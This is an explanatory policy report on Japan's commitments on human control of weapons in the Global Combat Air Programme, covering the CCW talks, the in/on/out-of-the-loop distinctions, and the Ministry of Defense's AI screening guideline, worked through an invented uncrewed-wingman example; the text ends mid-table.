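# Japanese and Italian positions on human control of weapons in the Global Combat Air Programme

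## GCAP and the decision to release a weapon

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) is a joint project of Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom to develop a crewed stealth fighter. The three governments launched it in 2022 and plan to have the aircraft in service from 2035. According to Grosswald's *GCAP Agency Awards Edgewing a GBP 4.6 Billion Development Contract*, the fighter will replace the Eurofighter Typhoon, which Britain and Italy fly, and Japan's F-2. Britain will probably fly both the Typhoon and the new fighter for some years, because the UK government's *Over £4 billion invested in next-generation fighter jet with new international contract* announced over £1.1 billion to upgrade and sustain its Typhoons into the 2040s.

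The planned fighter is part of the debate about autonomous weapons because artificial intelligence will support its pilot and the aircraft will direct drones and other assets. The manufacturer calls it a "flying team captain" in an account of long-range surveillance and strike missions in heavily contested airspace (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*). Each country chooses its own uncrewed wingmen, which are uncrewed aircraft that fly with a crewed fighter and take tasks from its pilot. Britain has set aside £300 million to begin developing an autonomous combat aircraft.

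### The customer, the contractor and the contracts

The three governments buy the aircraft through the GCAP Agency, which manages the programme and awards its contracts. The Agency is part of the GCAP International Government Organisation (GIGO), which the governments set up by treaty. The contractor is Edgewing, a joint venture launched in 2025 and owned equally by BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement. Edgewing is also the design authority, which means it is responsible for the aircraft's design and for approving changes to it. Airforce Technology reports that Edgewing will keep that role throughout the aircraft's service life.

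Edgewing received its first international contract in April 2026, which was worth £686 million and ran only to the end of June. Kington (2026), in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*, calls it a stop-gap, because Britain had not yet published the defence investment plan that would fund its share. Japan, which is anxious about the 2035 date, criticised the delay, and its prime minister reportedly threatened to pull out of a visit to Britain. Britain published the plan on the day the stop-gap expired, giving GCAP £8.6 billion over four years, more than the expected £6 billion. On 3 July the Agency awarded Edgewing a second contract, worth £4.6 billion and funded by all three governments. It runs from 1 July 2026 to 31 December 2027, according to UK Defence Journal.

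Accounts differ on how far the design has progressed. Edgewing, in *Next stage of trinational fighter jet programme takes off with £4.6bn contract* (2026), wrote that the July funding would complete the "advanced concept and assessment phase" and pay for further joint detailed design and development. Jennings, in *Edgewing awarded full international GCAP contract*, treats the award as the start of full design and development. Edgewing's account is safer to rely on because the company holds the contract and because the British government says the work under it includes establishing the aircraft's key requirements. At least some of those requirements were therefore still open in the second half of 2026.

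That timing matters for human control because it is easier to specify now that a pilot must confirm every target than to build that confirmation into a finished aircraft. During the March 2026 talks in Geneva, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a briefing on buying military AI. According to the summary published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, procurement is the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

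### The steps of an attack

The question of who decides to fire has several parts, because an attack passes through several steps and a human can be present at some and absent from others. In a simple, imaginary example, one pilot in a GCAP fighter and one uncrewed wingman flying ahead are on a mission to find and destroy mobile air-defence radars. Real missions also involve commanders on the ground, other aircraft and rules of engagement.

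| Step | What happens | Where a human can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The wingman's receiver picks up a radar signal and estimates where it comes from. | The pilot or a mission planner chose the search area. Nobody has to watch the sensor. |
| Identify | Software compares the signal with a stored library and labels the source as a particular type of air-defence radar. | The pilot checks the label against an image or another sensor, or takes it as given. |
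| Select | The wingman has found three such radars, and software puts one of them first. | The pilot picks the target, accepts the ranking or leaves the choice to the wingman. |
| Authorise | Someone decides that the wingman may attack this radar. | The pilot or a commander approves the target now, or approved a whole type of target earlier. |
| Release | The wingman launches a missile. | The pilot gives the command, or the wingman picks the moment once it has approval. |
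| Abort | A civilian lorry pulls up beside the radar and the attack has to stop. | The pilot cancels before launch. After launch, this works only if the missile can still receive a command. |

Engagement authority is the power to decide that forces may attack a particular target, regardless of who or what releases the weapon. In a fighter without a wingman, the pilot often gives final approval and releases the weapon within a few seconds, so the two acts are hard to tell apart. With a wingman, the pilot might approve a target and then turn to other work while the wingman flies into range, and the launch might come minutes later.

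Facts can change in that interval. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), gives the example of a civilian bus that is identified as a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but returns to civilian use and is protected again by the time the weapon hits. The ICRC considers this risk much lower for things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and therefore wants states to use autonomous weapons only against them. The radar in the example would pass that test, but the lorry beside it shows that a correct target can still have civilians next to it.

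Errors early in the sequence also affect later steps. A pilot who approves "radar, type A, 94 per cent" is approving a label that software produced. If the software has mistaken a civilian radar for a military one, the pilot's approval passes that error on to the next step. The value of the pilot's check depends on what the pilot can see and how long the pilot has to look while flying another aircraft.

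### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons commonly classify systems by the human's place in this sequence. No treaty defines the terms, and people use them loosely, but their usual meanings are as follows.

- **Human in the loop.** The machine waits for a person. The wingman shows the pilot a radar and cannot fire until the pilot approves that attack.
- **Human on the loop.** The machine goes ahead unless a person stops it. The wingman announces its target and fires after, say, ten seconds if the pilot has not cancelled.
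- **Human out of the loop.** After someone has activated the machine, it selects and attacks targets with nobody approving the individual attack and nobody supervising in a position to stop it.

The practical difference is what the wingman does when the pilot doesn't respond, either because the pilot is busy or because an enemy has jammed the radio link. A wingman with a human in the loop holds its fire, while one with a human on the loop fires unless it has been designed to stop when it loses contact. If it fires, the pilot is out of the loop, even if the arrangement is officially called something else. Links are most likely to fail in heavily contested airspace, where GCAP is supposed to operate. An air force that insists on approving each attack therefore accepts that its wingmen may be unable to shoot when it needs them most, which is the main military argument for giving the machine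 more freedom.

Pre-authorised engagement fits none of the labels well. A human approves a type of target, an area and a time limit, and the machine selects targets within them. For example, the pilot might clear the wingman to attack any radar of type A in one valley for the next thirty minutes. A defender can fairly call the attack a human decision because someone judged what to attack, where and when, though a critic can correctly answer that nobody looked at the particular radar the missile struck, or at what stood beside it. It is therefore more useful to ask which step a human performs, and with what information, than whether the aircraft as a whole has a human "in the loop".

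### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to all weapons, including new ones. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying the target and calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

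In the radar example, distinction applies mainly to identifying and selecting the target, and precaution applies to every step through to the abort. Proportionality is harder to build into a machine because it requires judging what destroying this radar is worth today, which depends on the wider operation, and weighing that against the lives of whoever is in the lorry. A signal library provides neither the judgement nor the comparison. Anews reports that, before the November 2026 talks, the UN human rights office questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires. The answer depends on the weapon's task, and a missile that seeks warships in open ocean raises fewer such questions than one that seeks vehicles in a town.

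Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. States must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it, so they cannot leave the review until the aircraft is ready. Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom are all parties to the Protocol, and each has a separate duty to conduct a review. The Protocol does not set a procedure or require states to publish the result, so the three governments could review the same function and reach different conclusions.

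### The Geneva talks and the meaning of "autonomous weapon"

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty meant to prohibit or restrict weapons that are excessively injurious or have indiscriminate effects (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Its protocols cover particular kinds of weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none covers autonomous weapons. In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings on the subject (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), and they later handed it to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The GGE works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In September 2026 it agreed on elements for a possible instrument, and in November the parties extended its work to 2028 without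 deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

States long disputed what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), the subject of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, characterised LAWS as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the addition of "identify" among the session's most debated issues. The extra word narrows the class, because if a system must perform all three tasks without a human, an uncrewed wingman that relies on a pilot to identify targets falls outside it, even if the wingman then chooses which target to attack and when.

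Pre-authorised engagement falls within the group's category of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The December draft already provided that a human setting the target's parameters does not by itself take a system out of the category. On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its report, the chair went further and put on record how the group understood the wording. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that people may single out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but that a system which chooses for itself within a class of targets remains a LAWS. He added that the test is what a system can do, not its main function or the purpose behind its design. On that reading, a wingman able to hunt radars by type would seem to qualify even when its pilot approves every shot.

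The wording describes a category but does not itself prohibit anything, and governments still differ on what human control requires within it. Türkiye, which is not part of GCAP or a party to Additional Protocol I, said at the same meeting that references to control should not require constant direct human control of a weapon, and that a machine may act within mission parameters a human has authorised beforehand. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), objected that the final report no longer referred to design and development, the stage GCAP has reached.

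### Three governments and one design

Britain, Italy and Japan have each made commitments about how far a machine may select and attack targets. The commitments differ in wording, legal weight and scope, but the three governments are paying one company, Edgewing, for one aircraft. The aircraft's software will present targets to a pilot, record an approval and pass a command to a wingman. The differences between the commitments may limit the design of the functions that decide who may authorise a weapon, or only the way each air force uses them. If a commitment covers only the use of weapons, each air force could set the same software to its own rules. If it also covers development, it could affect what Edgewing may build for all three, including options that one of them never intends to switch on.

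## What Japan has ruled out and what it still permits

Japan does not intend to develop autonomous weapons with lethal force that "operate completely without human involvement". The fullest version of this commitment is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies*, dated 24 May 2024. The commitment covers developing weapons as well as using them, so it already applies to GCAP while Edgewing is designing the aircraft. But it leaves Japan free to develop weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves for part of a mission, provided that people stay involved.

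### How the wording changed between 2016 and 2024

At an informal CCW meeting of experts in April 2016, Japan's delegation said the government was not planning to build "robots with humans out of the loop, which may be capable of killing indiscriminately". Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (2019) quotes that statement in a footnote, but itself uses the phrase "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Ambassador Nobushige Takamizawa said in Geneva on 25 March 2019 that Japan had not developed fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so, according to Associated Press' *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019). He also defended autonomous weapons under human oversight, saying they could save labour and reduce collateral damage.

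The promise was therefore already old by 2019, but Japan's attitude to international rules changed that year. Government sources told Kyodo News that Japan would start to support regulation (*Japan to back int'l efforts to regulate AI-equipped 'killer robots'*). It had previously urged caution because it feared that rules would hamper commercial AI.

In the 2019 paper, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said any rules should cover only fully autonomous lethal weapons that lack "meaningful human control". Its one example of such control was proper operation by a person who knows enough about the weapon. The ministry also wrote that Japan intended to develop and operate autonomous weapons with meaningful human control, and that states should not restrict the highly automated weapons already in service.

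By May 2024 Japan had replaced "meaningful human control" in its own formula with "human involvement" and "an appropriate level of human judgment", explaining that people use terms such as control, judgment and supervision in several senses. The change could still matter in practice. A pilot who presses a button without looking has no meaningful control over the attack, but it is harder to say that the attack was completely without human involvement.

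Japan has also left "lethal" undefined. In 2019 it suggested that states might focus on weapons designed to kill human beings directly, but it did not repeat the idea in 2024. The definition matters for the wingman in the radar example, whose missile is designed to destroy a radar but would also kill the crew in the vehicle. Destroying an occupied vehicle is lethal force in the ordinary sense, so it is safer to assume that the commitment covers it. An attack on an enemy drone with nobody aboard may fall outside the commitment.

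On 2 July 2024, less than six weeks after the working paper, Japan's Ministry of Defense adopted its first general policy on AI. The *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024) records that Japan had declared that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons with no human involvement. The statement is in the chapter on equipment research and development, so the position that diplomats had presented in Geneva was now also in the policy of the ministry that develops Japan's weapons.

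The same policy commits the ministry to using AI in seven fields, including uncrewed assets, where AI is to control the craft, decide its actions and help it work with crewed equipment. Elsewhere the ministry writes that AI only supports human judgment and that its users must ensure human involvement. These statements are compatible only if a machine may decide some of its own actions while a human stays involved, and a GCAP wingman would need the same arrangement.

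### The two categories that Japan wants states to prohibit

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs starts from a wide class of weapons, namely those that can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force once someone has activated them, without further intervention by an operator. The GGE's draft describes LAWS in nearly the same words. Japan does not want to prohibit the whole class. It argues that states should not permit the development or use of weapons in two categories:

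- Weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering by their nature, are inherently indiscriminate, or are incapable of complying with IHL for some other reason.
- Autonomous weapons with lethal force that operate completely without human involvement. Japan adds that these weapons lack "an appropriate level of human judgment" and that nobody can operate them within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

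The first category mostly restates existing law, which applies to weapons with or without AI, and it covers only weapons that cannot be used lawfully. A wingman that cannot tell a military radar from a civilian one would be unlawful to use over a city, but an air force might use it lawfully over open sea, where there are no civilian radars nearby. Japan also insists on distinguishing an unlawful attack from an unlawful weapon, so one unlawful strike would not put the wingman in this category.

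Japan's promise about illegal weapons is firmer than its promise about fully autonomous ones. It "will not" research, develop or operate a weapon whose use domestic or international law forbids. It says only that it "does not intend" to develop fully autonomous weapons, which is a statement of present policy that does not mention research or purchase. If a future treaty or Japanese law banned fully autonomous weapons, the firmer promise would also apply to them.

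### What "completely without human involvement" covers

The second category is ambiguous because the English text mentions the missing judgment and chain of command in a clause beginning with "which". The clause may define the category, so that a weapon operates "completely without human involvement" when judgment and a chain of command are missing. Or it may add conditions, so that a weapon belongs to the category only if nobody takes part in its operation and judgment and a chain of command are also missing. The 2016 sentence about robots is ambiguous in the same way. Japan may have meant that all robots with humans out of the loop might kill indiscriminately, or it may have ruled out only the ones that might.

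Both interpretations cover a weapon that nobody supervises and for which no commander is responsible. They differ when a person takes part in name only. Suppose the wingman shows its pilot a radar while the pilot is busy with an enemy fighter, and the pilot approves the attack within two seconds without checking anything. The wingman could fall into the category if a lack of human judgment helps define it, because nobody exercised judgment. If the category also requires that no person be involved at all, the pilot's button press keeps the wingman out.

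A further difficulty is that Japan joins the missing judgment to the missing chain of command with "and". If both have to be missing, the category would contain almost nothing that an organised military would buy, because an air force will normally have a commander responsible for each wingman. The table compares a broad interpretation, under which too little judgment is enough for a ban, with a narrow one that requires people to be absent altogether.

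| How the wingman attacks | Broad interpretation | Narrow interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses any target it likes, with no limits from a human and no commander responsible for it. | Banned | Banned |
| The pilot approves each target without the time or information to judge it. A commander is responsible for the mission. | Banned | Permitted |
| The pilot clears one type of radar in one valley for thirty minutes and knows how the wingman behaves. | Permitted if this is an appropriate level of judgment | Permitted |

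The Japanese wording favours the view that lacking human judgment and a chain of command is part of what defines a fully autonomous weapon. In January 2025, the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament summarised the working paper for Japanese readers in *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状* (2025). The summary puts both missing features in a single phrase linked to the weapon by *yō na*, roughly "of the kind that", so it seems to describe what fully autonomous weapons are like. "Completely" also modifies "autonomous" in the Japanese text, rather than the absence of people as in the English. This makes it harder to argue from the Japanese text that a token human role takes a weapon out of the class.

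There is also evidence for the narrow interpretation. In the working paper, Japan asks for human involvement "that allows for the exercise of appropriate levels of human judgment", which implies that a person can be involved without exercising much judgment. The short form of the commitment does not mention judgment. The distinction may matter less within Japan, because the Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) requires reviewers to ask about judgment and command separately from full autonomy.

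The broad interpretation fits Japan's purposes better, since a pilot who approves attacks blindly can't correct the machine's errors or reasonably be held responsible for them. But Japan has not ruled out the narrow interpretation, and a government that wanted a more autonomous wingman could rely on it.

### What stays open

Japan argues that weapons with some autonomous functions, appropriate human judgment and a responsible chain of command can reduce human error, improve compliance with international humanitarian law and save manpower. Its 2019 paper also argued that autonomous technology could make strikes more accurate and that machines do not tire over long hours. Neither that paper nor the later one offers evidence that such weapons make fewer errors in combat, and whether they do will depend on the weapon and the setting.

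The manpower argument is more concrete. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, writes that Japan's Self-Defense Forces have had serious trouble recruiting and retaining people since the 2010s, because the population is ageing and few young people want to join, and that the defence ministry sees automation as a key solution. But saving manpower conflicts with human involvement, because an air force saves most when one pilot directs several uncrewed wingmen, and each additional wingman leaves the pilot less time to look at any one target. Japan does not say how many machines one person may supervise.

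For weapons outside the two categories, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants restrictions or other measures to reduce risk. It considers it particularly important to limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. It mentions self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation as ways to enforce these limits, and leaves the details to draft articles it proposed with five other states in 2023.

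Those limits nearly describe pre-authorised engagement. In the radar example, a wingman that disarms itself after thirty minutes would be self-deactivating, and a maximum of two missiles would limit the scale. If a human always confirmed each target just before the shot, there would be much less need to restrict how long and how widely the machine could search. Japan evidently expects some permissible weapons to choose targets within boundaries people have set. However, it gives no figures, so a limit on duration could be thirty hours as well as thirty minutes.

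Japan also leaves the meaning of "meaningful" involvement open, writing that it may vary with a weapon's characteristics, performance and operational status, and with future technology. There is a good argument for this flexibility, because some tasks need less supervision than others, but it also allows the standard to fall without any announcement. An air force might require pilots to confirm every radar target in 2035, then after ten years of good results ask them to approve only the type of radar, and still call their involvement meaningful.

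Japan adds that states should consider human involvement throughout a weapon's life. If involvement at any stage were enough, the commitment would rule out no weapon, since people design, test and deploy them all. The verb "operate" prevents that reading because it ties the commitment to the period when the weapon is in use. Japan also asks that commanders and operators have sufficient information about the weapon, be able to use it as they intend, and be able to exercise judgment. It does not specify at which step of the attack they must exercise that judgment.

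### Japan's reasons

Japan concedes that international humanitarian law does not explicitly mention human involvement. It therefore has to argue that obeying the law requires it, and gives three kinds of reasons.

One objection concerns accountability. International humanitarian law places duties on the parties to a conflict, not on machines, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that if a weapon operated entirely alone, it could be hard to identify the responsible commander or operator. Better technology cannot remove this objection, because a court cannot try an uncrewed aircraft, however accurate it is.

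The objection is durable, but it requires only a person who can be found and held responsible, and that person need not have approved each target. An air force could appoint a commander to answer for whatever an unrestricted wingman attacks. Japan wrote in 2019 that states or individuals should be responsible for violations by autonomous weapons, as they are for violations by conventional ones. Punishing a commander for an attack that nobody could have foreseen would be unfair and would not prevent the next one, but that argument depends on Japan's second reason, predictability.

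Japan argues that a weapon without human involvement may not operate as its users intend and may cause unexpected harm to civilians. The 2024 policy of Japan's Ministry of Defense supports this point, warning that AI is less dependable in situations without precedent and less accurate when the data in use differ from the training data. The ministry also wrote that it has far less training data for its field than civilian developers have for theirs. An enemy could create a mismatch with the training data by changing how a radar transmits.

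Engineers can reduce this problem with better data and testing, especially for narrow tasks, so the argument from predictability may weaken over time. The argument also applies to weapons that Japan permits, since a pilot who sees only the software's label for a target will approve the software's mistakes. It is therefore a better reason to limit where and how an air force uses a weapon, and to give pilots independent information, than to ban a weapon only because no human is present.

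The third reason is doubt about compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). Japan believes that, "at least in the present moment", lethal weapons operating completely without human involvement "have not necessarily reached a stage of ensuring compliance with IHL". Both phrases are hedges, and the first makes the reason temporary. It would no longer apply if engineers could show that a weapon distinguishes lawful targets and weighs civilian harm well enough. Weighing civilian harm is the harder task for a machine, but assessments of AI made in 2024 may be badly out of date by the time the GCAP fighter enters service.

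Japan bases its commitment on all these points together and does not say which of them would be enough alone. If the doubt about compliance disappeared, the need for accountability would still rule out a weapon for which nobody was responsible, but not a highly autonomous wingman with a named commander, even if the government today would hesitate to build one.

### Whether Japan has renounced LAWS

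Several press reports made the commitment sound broader than it is. Jiji Press' *Japan renounces lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), published five weeks after the working paper, reported that Japan thought states should not permit the development and use of autonomous weapons systems, although Japan had written this only about its two categories. The article did quote the phrase "completely without human involvement" and mention the benefits that Japan sees in weapons with human judgment, but the headline included neither.

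Other outlets' wording varied. The Express Tribune's *Japan Rejects Development of Fully Autonomous Lethal Weapons* (2024) kept the words "fully autonomous". Yeni Şafak's *Japan takes stand against fully autonomous lethal weapons, submits policy to UN* (2024) kept them in its headline, but then relayed a Kyodo report that Japan did not intend to develop LAWS, without that qualifier. The Japan News article *Japan's Defence Ministry to use AI to search for targets* (2024), which covered the ministry's AI policy, translated the key phrase as a system that does not involve "human [judgment]". The brackets show that the newspaper supplied the word "judgment". The Japanese text uses *kan'yo*, which means involvement, and a person can be involved in an attack without judging the target.

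The Jiji headline is roughly right if LAWS are weapons that attack without human involvement, as Jiji described them. But states were still disputing the definition in 2024, and the headline does not fit the GGE chair's statement of September 2026. Under that statement, LAWS include weapons that select targets autonomously within a class, and Japan would permit some of these. "Renounces" also suggests a permanent undertaking, whereas Japan described what it does not intend to do.

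### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Japan repeated the position several times in 2025, including in the delegation's January summary, which was in Japanese. In April, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addressed military uses of AI other than LAWS, which it left to the CCW. The ministry wrote that human involvement is essential whenever the defence ministry applies AI and that people remain responsible for the effects. These statements extend the general principle to software that only advises a commander, but they do not widen the ban on weapons.

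The defence minister announced the Guideline on 6 June 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025). The Guideline made the commitment a condition for the ministry's own research projects, but made clear that the condition could change. The ministry calls the rule against fully autonomous lethal weapons a "current policy stance" and will consider revising it if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan believes it should follow. Those discussions will continue until 2028 under the GGE's extended mandate.

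In March 2026 Hinata-Yamaguchi still described Japan as having no intention to develop or deploy LAWS. He used the same shorthand as the press and reported no change of policy. None of these documents binds a later cabinet or shows whether Japan has changed its position since March 2026, for example in a revised national security strategy.

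## How Japan's defence ministry screens an AI weapon project

Japan has promised not to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Ministry of Defense's Guideline of June 2025 sets out how to check individual projects against that promise. Officials should follow it when they plan and run research and development projects that put AI into defence equipment. They first decide whether the AI can affect a weapon. If it can, one group of reviewers examines the plan before the project starts, asking whether the weapon would be lawful and what part humans would play in using it. Another group examines the technology as the work proceeds.

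The ministry also wants the Guideline to bring more AI into its equipment. In the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), the minister said the objectives were to manage risk and to make the rules predictable for companies that might take part. A few months earlier, ministry official Tomida Haruka, writing in a personal capacity in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), had argued that avoiding AI over safety concerns Japan could reasonably manage would put the country at a strategic disadvantage.

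An invented project can show how the screening works. Suppose the ministry wants to develop an uncrewed wingman that fights other aircraft. It flies ahead of a crewed fighter, and its machine-learning software labels the aircraft it detects, ranks the hostile ones and proposes a target. The project office plans three modes:

- **Single-target mode.** The pilot approves each target before the wingman attacks it.
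- **Zone mode.** The pilot clears the wingman to attack any enemy fighter of one type within a block of airspace for ten minutes. This is a pre-authorised engagement.
- **Lost-link mode.** If the wingman loses contact with the pilot, it goes on choosing and attacking targets, with no limit on type, area or time.

### Does the AI affect a weapon?

The ministry classifies a project by whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability. In the wingman it does, because the software's proposal influences which aircraft the missile hits. If the project used AI only to predict when the engine needed servicing, the output would not affect the missile and the project would be low-risk.

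The office running a low-risk project assesses its own work at ordinary progress meetings. It answers the same technical questions that reviewers ask about weapon projects, but no panel examines its answers. The project also does not go through the legal and policy review.

The ministry judges a project's risk by the AI's effect on the weapon and leaves the pilot's role for later reviews, so a human decision to fire does not make a project low-risk. The wingman would therefore need full screening even if single-target mode were its only mode. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons*, which drew on Japanese newspaper reports, however, described low-risk weapons as those with human judgment in the attack process.

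GCAP's pilot will have AI support, and software that only advises a pilot is harder to classify. Suppose AI in the fighter's cockpit labels a distant aircraft as hostile, and the pilot then fires a missile by hand. It is safer to treat such software as needing review, although a project office could argue that the label affects the pilot and not the missile. The ministry did not limit its test to direct effects, and a wrong label could lead to the same wrong attack whether the missile is on the fighter or the wingman.

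The published text does not specify who makes this classification. If the project office makes it, that office also decides whether anyone else will examine its work.

### The review before the project starts

A project whose AI affects a weapon goes to a body that slides from Japan's Ministry of Defense, *責任あるAI適用ガイドライン策定の意義* (2025), call the internal AI meeting. According to Jiji Press's *ＡＩ兵器審査、客観性が課題* (2025), the Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency (ATLA), the part of the ministry that develops and buys equipment, is at the centre of this body. Its reviewers include legal experts. There is no prototype to examine yet, so the reviewers question the project office about the functions it plans and how it expects the air force to use them.

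The reviewers apply two requirements, A-1 on lawfulness and A-2 on human involvement. Under A-1 they ask whether the concept

- includes measures to avoid superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering,
- distinguishes military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and attacks only the former,
- includes measures to prevent attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm,
- allows precautions at every stage from selecting a target to carrying out the attack, and
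- is otherwise usable under international and Japanese law.

The obvious danger is that the wingman mistakes an airliner for a military aircraft. The project office might suggest that the software compare its radar data with the identification signals that airliners broadcast, and not propose a target when the two conflict. Burning wreckage could also kill people on the ground, so the office might restrict attacks over towns. To allow for precautions, the pilot would need a way to cancel an attack at least until launch.

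These questions overlap with the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. But the Guideline does not mention Article 36, and a review of a concept cannot draw on test results. Japan would presumably still have to review the finished wingman before adopting it, when it would know from testing how often the software confuses one aircraft with another.

Under A-2, reviewers check whether the concept allows for an appropriate level of human judgment and ensures that the weapon operates within a responsible chain of human command and control. They also check whether the project would develop a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement. A-2 would apply to the wingman because it would attack crewed fighters.

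Single-target mode should pass if the pilot has the time and information to judge each target. Lost-link mode should fail because, once the link is gone, nobody can choose the targets, limit the search or stop an attack.

Zone mode is the difficult case because the pilot exercises judgment before the wingman has found a particular target. In its May 2024 working paper, Japan favours limits on target type, duration and area. Zone mode has all three, which is a good argument for approving it. But the reviewers would still have to decide whether ten minutes is short enough in that airspace, and there is no published figure to guide them.

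The answer could also depend on whether the text is read in English or Japanese. The English version, a provisional translation, requires only that the concept "allow for" human judgment. A project office could argue that a pilot who can check a target meets this requirement, even if the pilot never does so. The ministry's Japanese original reads more naturally as requiring human judgment to actually be part of the operation, which would make it harder to approve a wingman whose pilot could leave the checking to the software.

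If the reviewers find the project ineligible, the ministry cancels it. The Guideline does not provide for approving only some modes or for resubmitting a revised concept. A sensible project office would therefore remove lost-link mode before the meeting and have the wingman hold its fire and fly home when it loses contact. The review could then change a design without anyone recording a rejection.

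If the office makes that change and the wingman passes this review, the ministry classifies it as high-risk. Strictly speaking, the ministry gives that label only to projects that have passed.

A-2 is a policy, so the ministry could revise it to permit lost-link mode without any change in the law. The mode would still have to pass A-1, and it would be hard to show how a wingman that nobody can contact would abort an attack on an aircraft it had misidentified.

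### Who approves an attack, and when

Ministry staff who specialise in AI then carry out technical reviews of high-risk projects, asking outside experts for opinions when they think it necessary. They use seven requirements, B-1 to B-7, to check whether the prototype has the functions it needs to keep meeting A-1 and A-2 once the air force is using it. B-1 and B-2 bear most directly on engagement authority.

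B-1 concerns human responsibility. Japan's Ministry of Defense has its reviewers ask whether

- the design allows the operator to be involved and in control at an appropriate time and to an appropriate degree,
- the project has clearly defined the roles of the AI system and the operator, and
- it has clearly defined the operator's responsibility.

A pilot can approve a target too early or too late. If the wingman needs four minutes to get within range after approval, an airliner might fly close to the target in that time. The reviewers could reasonably ask for a second confirmation just before launch, or for a cancel command that works until launch. They could also object to a design that gives the pilot only two seconds to decide.

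Single-target mode and zone mode differ in the degree of human control. B-1 does not require a human to approve each target, so both modes could pass. The ministry also sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of wingmen per pilot. Reviewers must decide what is appropriate for each project. This suits equipment as different as aircraft and ground vehicles, but it makes the result hard for outsiders to predict.

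Defining the roles means deciding who performs each step of an attack. A project plan that has the pilot "supervise engagements" should fail because it doesn't settle whether the pilot or the software picks the target. A plan for zone mode could pass if it stated that the pilot sets the type of target, the airspace and the time limit, while the software selects the target and the moment of launch. Clearly defined roles help investigators find out who was responsible, but they don't guarantee the pilot much control, since the zone-mode plan gives most of the attack to the software.

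### Whether the pilot can disagree with the software

B-2 concerns the operator's understanding of the system. Reviewers ask whether operators can become familiar with its behaviour and performance limits, and whether the design includes measures against excessive reliance on the AI. They also ask whether the operator has a way to improve the system after noticing a malfunction.

Excessive reliance on the wingman's labels could undo the protection that single-target mode seems to offer. If the first two hundred labels are right, the pilot will probably stop checking them, and will then approve the next one without noticing that the aircraft is an airliner. The project office could display the radar data behind each label and have the software warn the pilot when an aircraft looks unlike anything in the software's training data. It could also put deliberate errors into training flights to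 see whether pilots catch them.

The ministry gives examples of how to check such things in an appendix, drawing on a toolkit from the US Department of Defense. One is a nine-question test of how far people trust a system, with statements such as "I understand the system's limitations." Another is software that attaches a confidence score and an outlier score to each prediction. These would be useful for the wingman, but the ministry offers them for reference and does not require them. The trust test has a weakness for this purpose, because a pilot who relies on the AI too much might give it excellent marks. A project office would learn more by recording how often pilots reject wrong labels.

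It is less clear what the ministry means by an operator improving the system, since a pilot in combat cannot retrain the software. The appendix links the question to faults that operators find in real use and recommends tools that detect when incoming data have drifted from the training data. For the wingman, the sensible solution would be for pilots to report errors after landing and engineers to fix them before the next mission.

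### The remaining technical requirements

The other five requirements concern the system's quality and safety more than the division of authority, but they affect how meaningful a pilot's approval is.

| Requirement | What reviewers ask, in short | A question about the wingman |
|---|---|---|
| B-3, fairness | Has the project set fairness requirements for its data and kept bias to an acceptable level? | Do the training data include enough airliners and friendly fighters? |
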